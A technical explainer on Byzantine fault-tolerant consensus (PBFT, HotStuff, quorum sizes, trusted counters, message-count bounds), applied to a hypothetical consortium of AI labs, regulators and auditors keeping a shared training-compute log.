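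Agreement is harder than broadcast because every member starts with its own figure. If all the honest members start with the same figure, they must settle on it. Suppose three of the seven members start with 4,000 and the other four with 9,000, and as many as four may be lying. Each group must allow for the possibility that the other group is lying, so it has to settle on its own figure. If all seven are honest, the two groups then settle on different figures and fail to agree. Signatures don't help, because each member has signed only one figure. Agreement can therefore tolerate only a minority of liars, a limit that Dufay and Wattenhofer (2026) restate in *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI*.

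Readers who arrive late also need an honest majority. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2024) attributes the much higher fault tolerance of signed broadcast to the assumption that readers follow the log from the start and pass messages on. An inspector who opens the training log a year later has done neither. Four dishonest members could invent an alternative history and show it to the inspector with valid signatures. Decentralized Thoughts (2021) likewise attributes the lower limit to the fact that a shared log, unlike broadcast alone, has to be provable to outsiders.

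All of this relies on a known time limit. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied networks in which delays may be unbounded for a time but eventually settle down. They proved that signatures don't raise the one-third limit there. Their proof can be told with A, R1 and U1 again, this time with signatures:

1. A is honest and signs 4,000, but U1's server is down. R1 hears nothing from U1 and cannot wait forever, so at some point it accepts 4,000.
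2. A is honest and signs 9,000, but R1's server is down. At some point U1 accepts 9,000.
3. Both servers are running, but the messages between R1 and U1 are late. A signs 4,000 for R1 and 9,000 for U1.

R1 cannot distinguish case 3 from case 1, and U1 cannot distinguish it from case 2, so they accept conflicting figures. A's two signatures prove that it cheated, but R1 and U1 see both only after they have accepted the figures. In a larger group, the same argument applies to three sets of up to $f$ members each. According to another Decentralized Thoughts post, the proof needs both a liar and late messages. If members could only crash, or if delays had a known limit, a group could tolerate more faults.

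For the seven-member consortium, the limits are:

| Message delays | Signatures | Task | Limit | Faults tolerated out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Known limit | No | Broadcast or agreement | $f < n/3$ | 2 |
| Known limit | Yes | Broadcast by one member | $f < n$ | 6 |
| Known limit | Yes | Agreement | $f < n/2$ | 3 |
| No known limit at first | Yes or no | Agreement | $f < n/3$ | 2 |

The consortium could plan for the third row and tolerate three faults, but the log would then be safe only if messages were never late. Castro and Liskov consider this assumption dangerous when there are attackers, because delaying an honest member's messages is generally easier than taking over its server. The fourth row is the sensible one for rival governments to plan for.

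### Three faulty members out of seven

The effect of exceeding the consortium's fault limit depends on what the faulty members do. If R1, C and U1 all go silent, four members remain, one short of a quorum. The log stops, but nobody's copy changes, and it can resume as soon as one of the three returns. Meanwhile, the labs can keep hashing and signing their hourly records, but no other member has accepted those hashes, so A could still rewrite that part of its record.

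Three members who equivocate can do more harm. Suppose A, B and U2 are faulty and A is the leader, the member that currently proposes the order of entries. A proposes an entry of 4,000 GPU-hours to R1 and U1, and one of 9,000 to R2 and C. A, B and U2 vote for both versions. The first version then has five valid signatures, from A, B, U2, R1 and U1, and the second also has five, from A, B, U2, R2 and C. As a result, R1's copy of the log conflicts with R2's.

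Anyone who compares the two sets of votes can see that A, B and U2 signed both. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (2025) describes a recovery procedure for protocols that leave this kind of evidence of fraud. The procedure restores a single log and undoes only recently accepted entries. If fewer than five-ninths of the members are faulty, as with three out of seven, they can cause at most one such conflict. Four faulty members out of seven, which is more than five-ninths but less than two-thirds, can cause at most two.

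This kind of recovery suits a payment system better than a training log. Undoing an entry reopens a part of the record that was supposed to be final, and A might have caused the split to replace the entry for hour 300.

### Choosing a different quorum

The consortium doesn't have to give lying and silence equal weight. With a quorum of $q$, two conflicting entries can both get in only if every member of the overlap is faulty, which takes at least $2q-n$ liars. Safety therefore survives up to $2q-n-1$ faults. Liveness needs $q$ working members, so it survives up to $n-q$. For seven members:

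| Quorum | Faults that safety survives | Faults that liveness survives |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 |

Each vote added to the quorum lets the log tolerate two more lying members but one fewer silent member. This holds only if the members use the larger quorum throughout, including when they replace a leader. With a quorum of four, the log would keep running with three members silent, but two quorums might share only one member, who could then split the log alone.

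Requiring all seven votes would make the log fragile, because any member could block it by not responding, just as any party could block a training run under the treaty proposals mentioned earlier. If each member's server were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, a log with a quorum of seven would be stuck for about 114 hours of a 1,680-hour run. With a quorum of six it would be stuck for about 3.4 hours, and with five for about three minutes.

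Looking at safety and liveness separately also shows what a fifth or sixth member changes. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) criticises the usual fault count for giving no reason to run five servers instead of four. Four members with a quorum of three are safe against one liar, and five with a quorum of four are safe against two, but either group stops if two members go silent. Six members with a quorum of four are safe against only one liar, but the log keeps running with two members silent.

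One reason to require six votes instead of five is that everyone notices when the log stops, but a split may go unnoticed until somebody compares two copies. The drawback is that any two members could then stop the log, for instance because they dislike the next entry.

*Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) offers a way around this by letting each reader choose how many votes to wait for. The members could run the log with a quorum of five while R2 waits for all seven votes before relying on an entry. A conflicting entry would need votes from five of those same seven members, so four liars could not produce it. If one member went silent, R2 would have to wait, but the other members could carry on.

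A larger quorum also changes how outsiders read the log. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, a reader asks the members for a result and trusts it once $f+1$ of them give the same answer. With two possible liars, three matching replies must include an honest one. But if the consortium chooses a quorum of six to withstand four liars, three matching replies could all come from liars. The reader can't require five matching replies either, because only three honest members might be left to answer.

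The reader should instead ask for the certificate, a set of six signed votes for the entry. Anyone can supply it, since even a liar cannot forge the honest members' signatures. A certificate doesn't show how many entries came later, so the reader must also ask several members how far the log has got. The votes must carry digital signatures rather than the message authentication codes that PBFT normally uses to save time. Those codes rely on secret keys shared between pairs of members, and, as *uBFT* (2022) points out, a recipient cannot pass them on as proof.

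### Trusted counters and why rivals might refuse them

The one-third limit exists because faulty members can send conflicting messages to different members. Special hardware can prevent this. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, by Veronese, Correia and colleagues, proposes MinBFT, a protocol in which each member's server contains a small tamper-proof component with a counter and a signing key. Whenever the member sends a protocol message, the component raises the counter by one and signs the message together with the new number. The component never uses a number twice, even if an attacker controls the rest of the server.

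Suppose A sends R1 the figure 4,000 as message 88. A cannot also send U1 the figure 9,000 as message 88, because the component will number that message 89. Members process each other's messages in order, so U1 detects that 88 is missing and waits for it.

With this protection, $2f+1$ members are enough. Five members could tolerate two faults, and seven could tolerate three with a quorum of four. Two quorums of four may share only one member, and *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) notes that this member may be faulty. The log stays safe because the member's counter prevents it from casting conflicting votes. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) proves more generally that the overlap must contain at least one member that is not fully Byzantine, such as one that lies but whose counter still works.

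Designers have tried to keep the trusted part small, since a simpler component is less likely to have bugs. According to *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023), the first protocol to need only $2f+1$ members relied on a trusted component spread across all the servers. Later designs moved to a local component in each server, and MinBFT needs only one counter. CheapBFT uses just $f+1$ active members until it detects a fault, then switches to MinBFT.

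Each consortium member keeps its own server, so lab A has unlimited access to the machine that is supposed to stop it from lying. Veronese and colleagues acknowledge that physical access by an attacker puts their approach at a disadvantage, because protecting hardware against physical attack is "at best complicated". If A broke its counter and messages between the other members were late, it could show one figure to three members and another to the other three. Each version would have four votes, including A's, so one dishonest member would have split the log. Without trusted hardware, the quorum would be five, and splitting the log would take three dishonest members.

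Recent attacks show that this is a practical risk. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the keys that fully updated Intel machines use to prove they are running protected software, which allowed them to forge such proofs. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system, which a member already has on its own server. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their products are meant to prevent.

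These attacks target general-purpose processors, so they don't show that every dedicated counter chip would fail. MinBFT can run on simpler security chips, but the members would have to agree on who makes them. If an American company made them, lab C and regulator R2 would have to trust that it had not kept a copy of the keys or built in a backdoor. American members would have the same concern about a Chinese chip.

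The consortium could still use counters without making the whole log depend on them. *DuoBFT* (2020) gives a single log two rules for accepting entries, only one of which relies on trusted hardware. Members who trust the chips could act on an entry early, while R2 waited for the ordinary five votes.

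## How the members agree on one entry, step by step

Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), which Castro and Liskov published in 1999, is the best-known protocol for collecting the five votes that an entry needs. One member at a time acts as leader and proposes an entry for each position in the log. The other members check the proposal, vote in two rounds and replace the leader if entries stop being added to the log.

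In PBFT, a view is the period under one leader, and the views are numbered. The seven members A, B, C, R1, R2, U1 and U2 are numbered 0 to 6 in that order. The leader of view $v$ is member $v \bmod 7$, the remainder after dividing $v$ by 7. B leads view 1, C leads view 2, and B's next turn comes in view 8. Because everyone knows the order in advance, a faulty member cannot make itself the next leader.

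### From request to reply

At the end of hour 300, lab A signs an entry containing the batch root for that hour. B is the leader and the next free position is 5,210.

1. Request. A sends the entry to the other six members. In the 1999 version A would write only to B at first, and to the others if it got no answer. Writing to everyone from the start costs five more short messages and lets all the members see what B should be proposing.
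2. Pre-prepare. B assigns the entry to position 5,210 and sends the other six a signed message with the view number, the position and the entry's hash. Each of them checks both signatures, confirms that it is in view 1 and makes sure that it hasn't accepted a different hash for position 5,210 in this view. The position must also lie within a fixed window, which prevents B from using up the numbering by jumping to position one billion.
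3. Prepare. Each member that accepts the proposal sends a signed prepare message to all the others, repeating the view, position and hash. B's proposal counts as B's vote, so a member needs the proposal and four matching prepares, which can include its own. These five votes form a prepared certificate.
4. Commit. A member with a prepared certificate sends a signed commit message to all the others. Once it has five matching commits, including its own, it accepts the entry, provided that it has already accepted everything at earlier positions.
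5. Reply. Each member tells A the result, and A waits for three matching replies. As a member itself, A also sees the commits. It can keep five of them as a certificate to show an inspector later.

Members send most of the messages in steps 3 and 4, when every member messages every other member. A message takes roughly a tenth of a second to cross the Pacific, so the whole procedure takes about half a second if nothing goes wrong.

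B cannot change A's figure, because it cannot forge A's signature. But it could assign position 5,210 to A's entry in some messages and to an entry from C in others. At most one of these entries can get a quorum of votes in the prepare round, because any two quorums share an honest member, and honest members vote for only one entry per position in each view.

### Why one round of votes is not enough

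The prepare round settles the order only for as long as B remains leader. Suppose the members dropped the commit round and accepted an entry as soon as they had a prepared certificate. The following failure, adapted from Harvard's *PBFT*, a set of course notes, needs only two faulty members, here A and B:

1. A signs two versions of hour 300. B proposes the one with 4,000 GPU-hours to C, R1 and U1, and the one with 9,000 to R2 and U2.
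2. C and R1 vote for 4,000, while R2 and U2 vote for 9,000. A votes for 4,000 in a message that it sends only to U1.
3. U1 now has five votes for 4,000, from A, B, C, R1 and itself, so it accepts that version. But U1's connection has a fault that lets it receive messages and not send them, so nobody else finds out.
4. The remaining members have too few votes for either version, and they replace B with C. C asks what the others have seen and hears from four of them. C and R1 have the 4,000 version, while R2, U2 and A report the 9,000 version.
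5. C proposes 9,000. All five vote for it and accept it.

U1's copy now conflicts with everyone else's, even though C made a reasonable choice. C could not tell whether U1 had accepted something or had crashed before voting, and it could not wait indefinitely.

With the commit round in place, U1 would still get its prepared certificate in step 3, but it would then need five commits. The other honest members would have no certificate, so they would send none. U1 could collect at most three, from A, B and itself, so it would accept nothing.

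When the leader changes, the new leader receives a prepared certificate for any entry that an honest member has already accepted. That member has seen five commits, at least three of them from honest members that hold a prepared certificate. The new leader waits to hear from five members, so it misses at most two, and at least one of those three certificates reaches it. Decentralized Thoughts (2025), which restates PBFT in modern terms, describes the second vote as when members lock onto a value.

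A consortium could drop the commit round if it accepted a lower fault limit. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *Partial Synchrony Progress Cheat Sheet*, a 2025 protocol called Minimmit finishes in two rounds, a proposal and one vote, but tolerates faults in only 20% of the members. A consortium of seven could then tolerate one faulty member instead of two. Dropping the round would save a tenth of a second on an hourly report, which is too little to justify the lower limit.

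### When the leader ignores an entry

Suppose B leaves out A's entry for hour 301, perhaps because it wants a rival's record to show a gap. The other members also have the entry, and each started a timer when it arrived.

B might skip A's entries and try to avoid suspicion by handling everyone else's promptly. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) describes a defence in which members queue waiting entries and stop the timer only when the first in the queue has gone through, so B cannot keep skipping A.

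When the timers run out, the members carry out a view change:

1. R1's timer expires. R1 stops voting in view 1 and sends everyone a signed view-change message for view 2. The message includes proof of R1's last checkpoint (an agreed summary of the log up to some position) and its prepared certificates for later positions.
2. The other members do the same as their own timers expire. A member that receives view-change messages from three others joins in without waiting any longer. Two faulty members therefore cannot remove a working leader by themselves.
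3. C, the leader of view 2, collects five view-change messages, including its own. It sends everyone a new-view message that contains all five, together with its proposals for the positions after the last checkpoint.
4. Each member works out from the same five messages what C should have proposed. If C's list is different, the member rejects it, and the group moves on to view 3 under R1.
5. The members run both voting rounds again for the proposals on the list. If a member has already accepted an entry, it does not add it a second time.

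The five messages determine what C must put on the list. If any of them contains a prepared certificate for a position, C must propose the certified entry again. If there are certificates for that position from several views, C must use the one from the latest view. For a position with no certificate, C proposes a null entry, which fills the gap and has no other effect.

The table shows how this might work out if the last checkpoint was at position 5,120 and everything up to 5,210 had gone smoothly.

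| Position | Situation at the end of view 1 | What C proposes in view 2 |
|---:|---|---|
| 5,210 | All honest members have accepted A's entry for hour 300 | The same entry |
| 5,211 | B proposed an entry of its own, but nobody collected five votes | A null entry |
| 5,212 | Only R1 has a prepared certificate for an entry from U2 | U2's entry if R1's message is among the five, otherwise a null entry |
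| 5,213 | Only R2 has five commits for an entry from U1 | U1's entry, because at least three honest members have a certificate for it |
| 5,214 | Unused | A's entry for hour 301 |

Either outcome at position 5,212 is safe. No honest member can have accepted U2's entry, since that would have taken five commits. If C fills the position with a null entry, U2's entry goes back in the queue and gets a later position.

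If C ignores A too, the members replace it in the same way. They double the timer after each failed attempt so a slow network does not make them abandon one honest leader after another. If at most two members are faulty, the third leader in a row must be honest.

Designers have repeatedly made mistakes in this part of such protocols, especially when trying to save a voting round. *Revisiting Fast Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2018) points out errors in two well-known faster protocols, Zyzzyva and FaB. Honest members could accept conflicting entries in Zyzzyva, and FaB could get stuck. *Revisiting Fast Tendermint* (October 2026) reported that a faster version of a widely used successor to PBFT could also break agreement, and offered two repairs. A log with a few entries an hour gains almost nothing from these shortcuts, so the consortium would do better to use an older protocol that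 many people have examined.

### Checkpoints and old messages

Members must keep their votes for a time after accepting an entry, because the next leader may need the certificates. But if they kept everything, every view change would have to cover the entire history of the log. PBFT avoids this with checkpoints, which Castro and Liskov took every 128 requests in their tests.

With the same interval, the next checkpoint after 5,120 is at position 5,248. When a member reaches it, the member hashes the state of its copy and sends the others a signed message with the position and the hash. Five matching messages make the checkpoint stable. A member can then discard its proposals and votes up to position 5,248, and the window of permitted positions moves forward. If each of the three labs has one run and reports hourly, 128 entries take about 43 hours.

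Checkpoints also help members that have been offline. If U2's server is down for a week, U2 can copy the missing part of the log from any other member, even a dishonest one, and check the result against the hash that five members signed.

Hackers are a separate problem for a log meant to last for years. Two break-ins are within the fault limit, but a patient attacker might take over a third server before anyone noticed the first two. The 2002 version of the protocol therefore restarts each server from a clean copy of the software every few minutes, even if nothing seems wrong. The fault limit then applies to a short period instead of the system's lifetime. In one test, Castro and Liskov shortened this period to four minutes, which slowed the system by 16%. The procedure works only if the attacker has no physical access to the server, so it protects lab A from outsiders but not the other members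 from lab A.

### Signatures instead of authentication codes

The steps above assume that members sign all their messages. In PBFT's fast mode they sign only the messages for changing the leader. For everything else they use message authentication codes, which depend on a key shared by the sender and the recipient.

These codes can't prove to an inspector how C voted, because R1 could have produced the code on C's vote itself. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, found that the codes make it impossible to prove, after a split, who cheated, whereas signed votes make it possible to identify at least $f+1$ culprits if no more than $2f$ members are faulty.

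Castro and Liskov chose the codes for speed. On a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, signing a message took 43 milliseconds and checking a signature took 0.6, while an authentication code took about a hundredth of a millisecond. The time saved made a large difference to a file server but would hardly matter to the consortium. For each entry, an ordinary member signs two votes and checks up to 13 signatures from others, which would take less than a tenth of a second even on that old processor.

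The consortium would also have to keep some of the votes that PBFT allows members to discard. Five modern 64-byte signatures take up 320 bytes per entry, or about 540 kilobytes for a run with 1,680 hourly entries, so storage is no obstacle.

*IA-CCF* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2021) describes a ledger for consortia that Castro helped build along these lines. Members write their votes into the ledger, and each signed vote includes the root of a hash tree over the earlier contents. A vote for hour 300 would therefore commit the voter to everything before it.

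Their design needs only one signature per member for each batch of entries. A member puts the hash of a secret random number into its signed prepare message and later reveals the number instead of signing a commit. Only that member knew the number, so anyone can verify that the member reached the commit stage. The prototype handled more than 47,000 transactions per second, which suggests that signing would be fast enough even if the labs reported far more often than once an hour.

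### A rule that gives everyone the same answer

PBFT keeps the copies identical only if every honest member gets the same result from the same entry. Suppose, for example, that the consortium counted a report as late if it arrived more than ten minutes after the hour. A's entry might reach R1 nine minutes and 59 seconds after the hour and U2 two seconds later. If each checked its own clock after the voting, R1 would record the report as on time and U2 would record it as late, even though both were honest.

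Castro and Liskov solve this by having the members agree on the time too. The leader collects signed clock readings from five members and attaches them to the entry, and everyone uses the median. If at most two of the five members lie, the median is within the range of the honest readings. B therefore cannot mark A's report as late by inventing a time.

Opinions cause the same difficulty as clocks. An auditor that finds A's figure of 4,000 GPU-hours implausible should still vote for the entry if the entry passes the formal checks. It can then file its objection as a separate entry. If members voted on whether they believed A, three honest sceptics could block the report, and the log would contain neither the figure nor the dispute.

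Members running different software versions could also disagree. Castro and Liskov recommend that members run different implementations, because otherwise one bug could disable all the servers at once. But those implementations have to agree on every odd case, such as a report for an hour in which the run was paused, which is a good reason to keep the acceptance rule short. Any change to the rule should be an entry that takes effect from a stated position in the log, so that no member applies it early. Shamis and colleagues handle changes of rules and membership in a similar way.

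The point at which members compare results also matters. In the design by Shamis and colleagues, the leader includes its result in the proposal, and the others repeat the calculation before voting. If they get a different result, they reject the proposal and start a view change. An unnoticed difference in clocks or software can then stop the log, but it can't leave honest members with different copies, which would be worse for a record meant as evidence.

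### The 1999 test and later systems

Castro and Liskov tested PBFT by building a shared file service on four servers, enough to tolerate one fault. The servers were DEC Alpha workstations with 133 MHz processors on an isolated 10-megabit network. A single client ran a standard test that imitates software development by copying, reading and compiling files. The test took 64.48 seconds on the PBFT service and 62.52 seconds on the operating system's ordinary, unreplicated file service, a difference of 3%.

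This well-known figure understates how much the protocol slowed the service. The ordinary service had to write some changes to disk before replying, while the new one relied on copies on several servers. When Castro and Liskov ran their own file service without replication, it finished in 51.07 seconds, so replication made it 26% slower. An operation that did nothing took 3.35 milliseconds with the protocol and 0.82 without it. The tests also involved no change of leader, which the software did not yet support.

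The 2002 paper filled some of these gaps, using faster machines. Increasing the number of servers from four to seven, the size of the consortium, slowed the file test by 3% and very small operations by up to 30%. With four servers, a view change took about 0.6 milliseconds when the system was idle and an average of 7 milliseconds when half of the client's operations were writes. One view change took 607 milliseconds because a server had to fetch a checkpoint it had missed. All the machines were on one local network. In a consortium spread across continents, the members would spend far more time waiting for messages than calculating.

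Many later systems descend from PBFT. Jae Kwon, who created Tendermint, calls it a variant of PBFT in *Tendermint vs PBFT*. Like PBFT, Tendermint uses a proposal and two rounds of votes, but its members handle a change of leader differently. *Back to the Future* (2026) explains that a member locks onto an entry that may have been accepted and votes for a different one only if it sees a more recent certificate. This removes the need for PBFT's elaborate view change.

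Decentralized Thoughts (2019) traces how several other protocols developed. SBFT speeds up the normal case, and HotStuff adds a round of voting so that leader changes require less communication. LibraBFT, designed for the cryptocurrency Diem, is based on HotStuff. The blockchain Aptos uses a protocol based on Jolteon, which builds on PBFT. Tendermint has become CometBFT.

PBFT keeps a leader until something goes wrong, while Tendermint and HotStuff change leaders after every attempt to add a block of entries. Keeping the same leader is more efficient, but that leader can favour its own entries in ways that are hard to detect. The consortium has few entries to log and its leaders would be rival labs, so regular rotation would probably suit it better.

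Most of the practical experience with these protocols comes from cryptocurrencies. MIT's *Security* (2024), a set of lecture notes, observes that Byzantine fault tolerance is not widely used elsewhere, because organisations usually try to prevent or detect break-ins instead. That approach works when one organisation owns all the servers, but in the consortium the owner of a server may be the attacker.

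## How the message count grows and how many members it allows

In PBFT every member sends its votes to all the others, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the number of messages. For seven members with a few entries an hour the traffic is negligible, and even a hundred members could vote over ordinary internet connections. Changing the leader generates far more traffic, because members send each other whole certificates. With quantum-safe signatures, a change of leader takes more than a minute once the group reaches somewhere between 15 and 60 members, depending on how often they take checkpoints.

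### One batch of entries

The leader can group waiting entries into a batch, and the members then vote once for the whole batch. The leader sends its proposal to the other $n-1$ members. Each of those members sends a prepare message to everyone else, and finally all $n$ members send a commit message to everyone else:

$$(n-1) + (n-1)^2 + n(n-1) = 2n(n-1)$$

Each member sends two messages to every other member, or $2(n-1)$ in all. The leader sends a proposal and a commit, and the others send a prepare and a commit. In the seven-member consortium, that makes 12 messages per member and 84 in total. These counts exclude the entries and the replies to whoever submitted them.

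The size of a message depends mostly on its signature. A large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures in common use today, so the table also shows figures for ML-DSA, the main quantum-safe signature standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) gives 64 bytes for an ordinary Ed25519 signature and 3,309 bytes for ML-DSA-65, the middle of three strengths. The table adds an assumed 100 bytes per message for the vote and the network's addressing.

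| Members | Messages per batch | Total with Ed25519 | Total with ML-DSA-65 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 24 | 3.9 KB | 82 KB |
| 7 | 84 | 14 KB | 290 KB |
| 10 | 180 | 30 KB | 610 KB |
| 31 | 1,860 | 310 KB | 6.3 MB |
| 100 | 19,800 | 3.2 MB | 67 MB |

If 100 members handled one batch a minute, 67 megabytes per batch would average 0.09 megabits per second for each member, about 1% of a 10-megabit connection. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) measured 251 microseconds to make an ML-DSA-65 signature and 66 microseconds to check one. At those speeds, each member would need roughly 14 milliseconds per batch to sign two messages and check about 199 signatures.

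The message authentication codes that Castro and Liskov used for speed are less attractive in a group this large. A member attaches a separate 10-byte code for each recipient, so with 100 members the codes add 990 bytes to every message, about 15 times the size of an Ed25519 signature.

### What batching saves

The number of votes depends on the number of batches, regardless of their contents. In PBFT, the leader proposes an entry immediately when load is low. When too many proposals are in progress, it holds new requests and later proposes them as a single batch.

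A large training run could produce more than 100 raw records a second. If seven members voted on each record separately, they would exchange about 8,800 messages a second, and each member would need to send 34 megabits per second with ML-DSA-65 signatures. With 100 members, each would need to send 565 megabits per second. Voting once an hour on a single batch root replaces all these separate votes.

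Grouping records saves less when the leader does it than when the lab does. Suppose lab A signs 1,000 records separately and the leader proposes them together. The members still cast only 84 votes, but each record carries its own 3.3-kilobyte signature and must reach six other members, so sending the records takes 21 megabytes. If A puts the same records under one root and signs the root, it sends 21 kilobytes.

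### Replacing the leader

To replace a leader, each member sends everyone a view-change message with its prepared certificates. With 100 members, a certificate contains 67 votes, whose ML-DSA-65 signatures take up 222 kilobytes. If each member sends one certificate to the other 99, the 9,900 copies total about 2.2 gigabytes. The size of a certificate grows with $n$ and the number of copies with $n^2$, so the total grows with $n^3$.

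The actual amount of data is higher because each view-change message must also include 67 signatures to prove the last checkpoint, which brings the total to 4.4 gigabytes. The new leader then sends everyone a new-view message containing 67 of the view-change messages it received, which adds 2.9 gigabytes. The same exchange among seven members takes 2.4 megabytes.

These figures assume that only one batch has gone through the prepare round since the last checkpoint. A view-change message must include a certificate for every such batch, even if the members have already accepted it. With a checkpoint every 128 positions, the messages could be about 65 times as large just before a checkpoint. Seven members would then exchange roughly 150 megabytes, and 100 members more than 470 gigabytes. The members could avoid this by taking a checkpoint after every batch, but that would add $n(n-1)$ messages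 per batch, half as many as the votes.

A faulty leader may have a faulty successor. If 33 faulty members of the 100 led in turn, the view-change messages alone would total about 145 gigabytes, even with frequent checkpoints.

*HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) describes how the 2002 version of PBFT shrinks the new leader's message. The leader includes the most recent certificate only once, along with signed statements from a quorum of members that they did not vote for anything more recent. With 100 members, the leader would send 44 megabytes instead of 2.9 gigabytes.

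### How HotStuff avoids the all-to-all votes

HotStuff, the protocol that Yin and colleagues proposed, sends every vote through the leader. In the seven-member consortium, with B as leader, one batch goes as follows:

1. B sends everyone its proposal, along with the most recent certificate it knows of.
2. Each member signs a vote and sends it to B alone.
3. B combines five votes into a certificate and sends the certificate to everyone.
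4. The members and B repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more. A member accepts the batch when it receives the third certificate.

This takes $7(n-1)$ messages, so seven members send 42 instead of 84, and 100 members send 693 instead of 19,800. But it requires seven consecutive steps, whereas PBFT requires three. If each step takes a tenth of a second, a vote takes 0.7 seconds instead of 0.3.

HotStuff's extra round of votes reduces the number of messages needed to change the leader. A member locks onto a proposal only after a quorum has confirmed that it holds a certificate for that proposal. When C takes over from B and hears from five members, at least one honest member among them has the certificate. C can then extend the most recent certificate it receives without proving to everyone what the others reported. Each member therefore sends one certificate to C, and nobody needs to send certificates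 to all the others. Tendermint needs only two rounds of votes, but a new leader has to wait for the longest delay the network might have before proposing.

A pipelined version of HotStuff saves more messages by letting one vote serve as the first round for one batch, the second for the batch before it and the third for the one before that. This suits a busy payment system, but in a log with one batch a minute, lab A's entry would have to wait for three more batches to become final unless the leader sent empty proposals in the meantime.

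HotStuff saves bytes only if the leader can compress a quorum of votes into one short signature. Otherwise, each certificate is a list of signatures, and B sends four of these lists to every member for each batch. With ML-DSA-65, 100 members would exchange about 89 megabytes per batch, nearly all of it sent by the leader, compared with 67 megabytes in PBFT. Seven members would exchange about 460 kilobytes, compared with 290 in PBFT. Even with plain lists, a HotStuff leader change among 100 members would require only about 22 megabytes of incoming certificates.

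### Why the square is hard to avoid

Danny Dolev and Rüdiger Reischuk proved in 1985 that the number of messages any deterministic agreement protocol needs in the worst case grows with the square of the number of faults it tolerates. This holds even if the members sign their messages and know how long delivery can take.

Lewis-Pye (2026), in *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication*, gives a simplified version of the proof. With 100 members, of whom 33 may be faulty, it runs like this:

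1. Pick 17 members, including auditor U1, and suppose that all 17 are faulty. They don't exchange messages with one another, and they ignore everything from the other 83 members. Otherwise they follow the protocol.
2. If the other 83 send at least 17 messages to each of them, the honest members have sent at least $17 \times 17 = 289$ messages, and the bound holds.
3. Otherwise, at least one of the 17 is due to receive at most 16 messages. Say it is U1.
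4. Now suppose instead that U1 is honest. The 16 others in its group are still faulty, and so are the members, at most 16, who would have written to U1. They withhold those messages but do everything else correctly. That makes at most 32 faulty members, which is within the limit.
5. U1 now receives nothing at all, and the remaining honest members cannot tell this case from the first one.

U1 can only fall back on some default, which will be wrong if the others have accepted something else. To prevent this, the members must send enough messages that the faulty ones cannot isolate any member.

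This argument gives a lower bound of only 289 messages where PBFT uses 19,800, and a lower bound of one message for seven members with two faults. The bound describes how the message count grows, and it gives the consortium no reason to expect many messages.

Lewis-Pye also found that members can settle the outcome with a number of bits close to proportional to $n$, provided that message delays have a known limit and the faulty share is somewhat below a third. A small fraction of the honest members may still have the wrong answer. One more exchange, in which every member writes to every other and adopts the majority answer, corrects them. The quadratic message count comes from making sure that every honest member learns the result.

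### Weaker rules and matching protocols

A consortium might try to save messages by using a weaker rule, under which members must accept A's entry only if all of them are honest and all received that entry at the start. In every other case, they may agree on a null entry. The 1985 proof does not cover this rule because its scenarios contain faults that members can detect, and the rule lets them agree on the null entry whenever they detect one.

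Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*, proved that even this rule needs a quadratic number of messages. They imagine two small groups that stop receiving messages from outside. If the rest send few messages, most members of a cut-off group miss messages from only a few senders. Those senders could be the faulty ones and the cut-off members honest, so these members must reach the same decision as everyone else. They then cut off the two groups at almost the same moment, just as the rest stop falling back on the null entry. One group settles on the null entry and the other on the real one, so the rest cannot agree with both.

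The same bound applies to every agreement problem except trivial ones, in which members can always give the same answer without communicating. The guaranteed minimum is again low, at $f^2/32$ messages, or about 34 when 33 of 100 members may be faulty. The proof covers only cases where at least eight members may be faulty, so it does not apply to a consortium of seven.

HotStuff is consistent with the bound, even though its communication under one leader grows only in proportion to $n$. Up to $f$ leaders in a row may be faulty, and the communication over $f+1$ attempts adds up to a quadratic total. Yin and colleagues therefore gave $n^2$ as HotStuff's worst case.

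*Byzantine Consensus is Θ(n²)* (Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues, 2022) gives a higher figure because it counts the messages that bring all members to the same leader at the same time. HotStuff leaves this to a separate component. In DiemBFT, a mature version of HotStuff, every member writes to every other member at each change of leader, so the worst-case message count is cubic in the number of members. With 100 members and 34 attempts, these exchanges alone could require about 337,000 messages.

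The SQUAD protocol has the members synchronise once for every $f+1$ leaders. Between synchronisations, each member moves from one leader to the next by its own clock, without sending anything. At least one of the $f+1$ leaders is honest, so once messages arrive on time, the members reach a decision within those leaders' turns. Total communication is quadratic in the number of members, which matches the lower bound under partial synchrony.

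Lewis-Pye (2022), in *Quadratic worst-case message complexity for State Machine Replication*, independently developed much the same idea and applied it to a continuing log. His protocol also runs as fast as the network allows when leaders are honest, and its average number of messages per batch grows only in proportion to $n$. For seven members, synchronising once every three leaders would save at most 84 messages, so the consortium would hardly notice the difference.

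### Threshold signatures and who holds the keys

HotStuff and the protocols that match the bound in bytes use threshold signatures. The members have one public key in common, and each holds a different share of the private key. The leader can combine partial signatures from any five of the seven members into a single signature of fixed length. The combined signature shows that a quorum voted, because it cannot be made with only four partial signatures.

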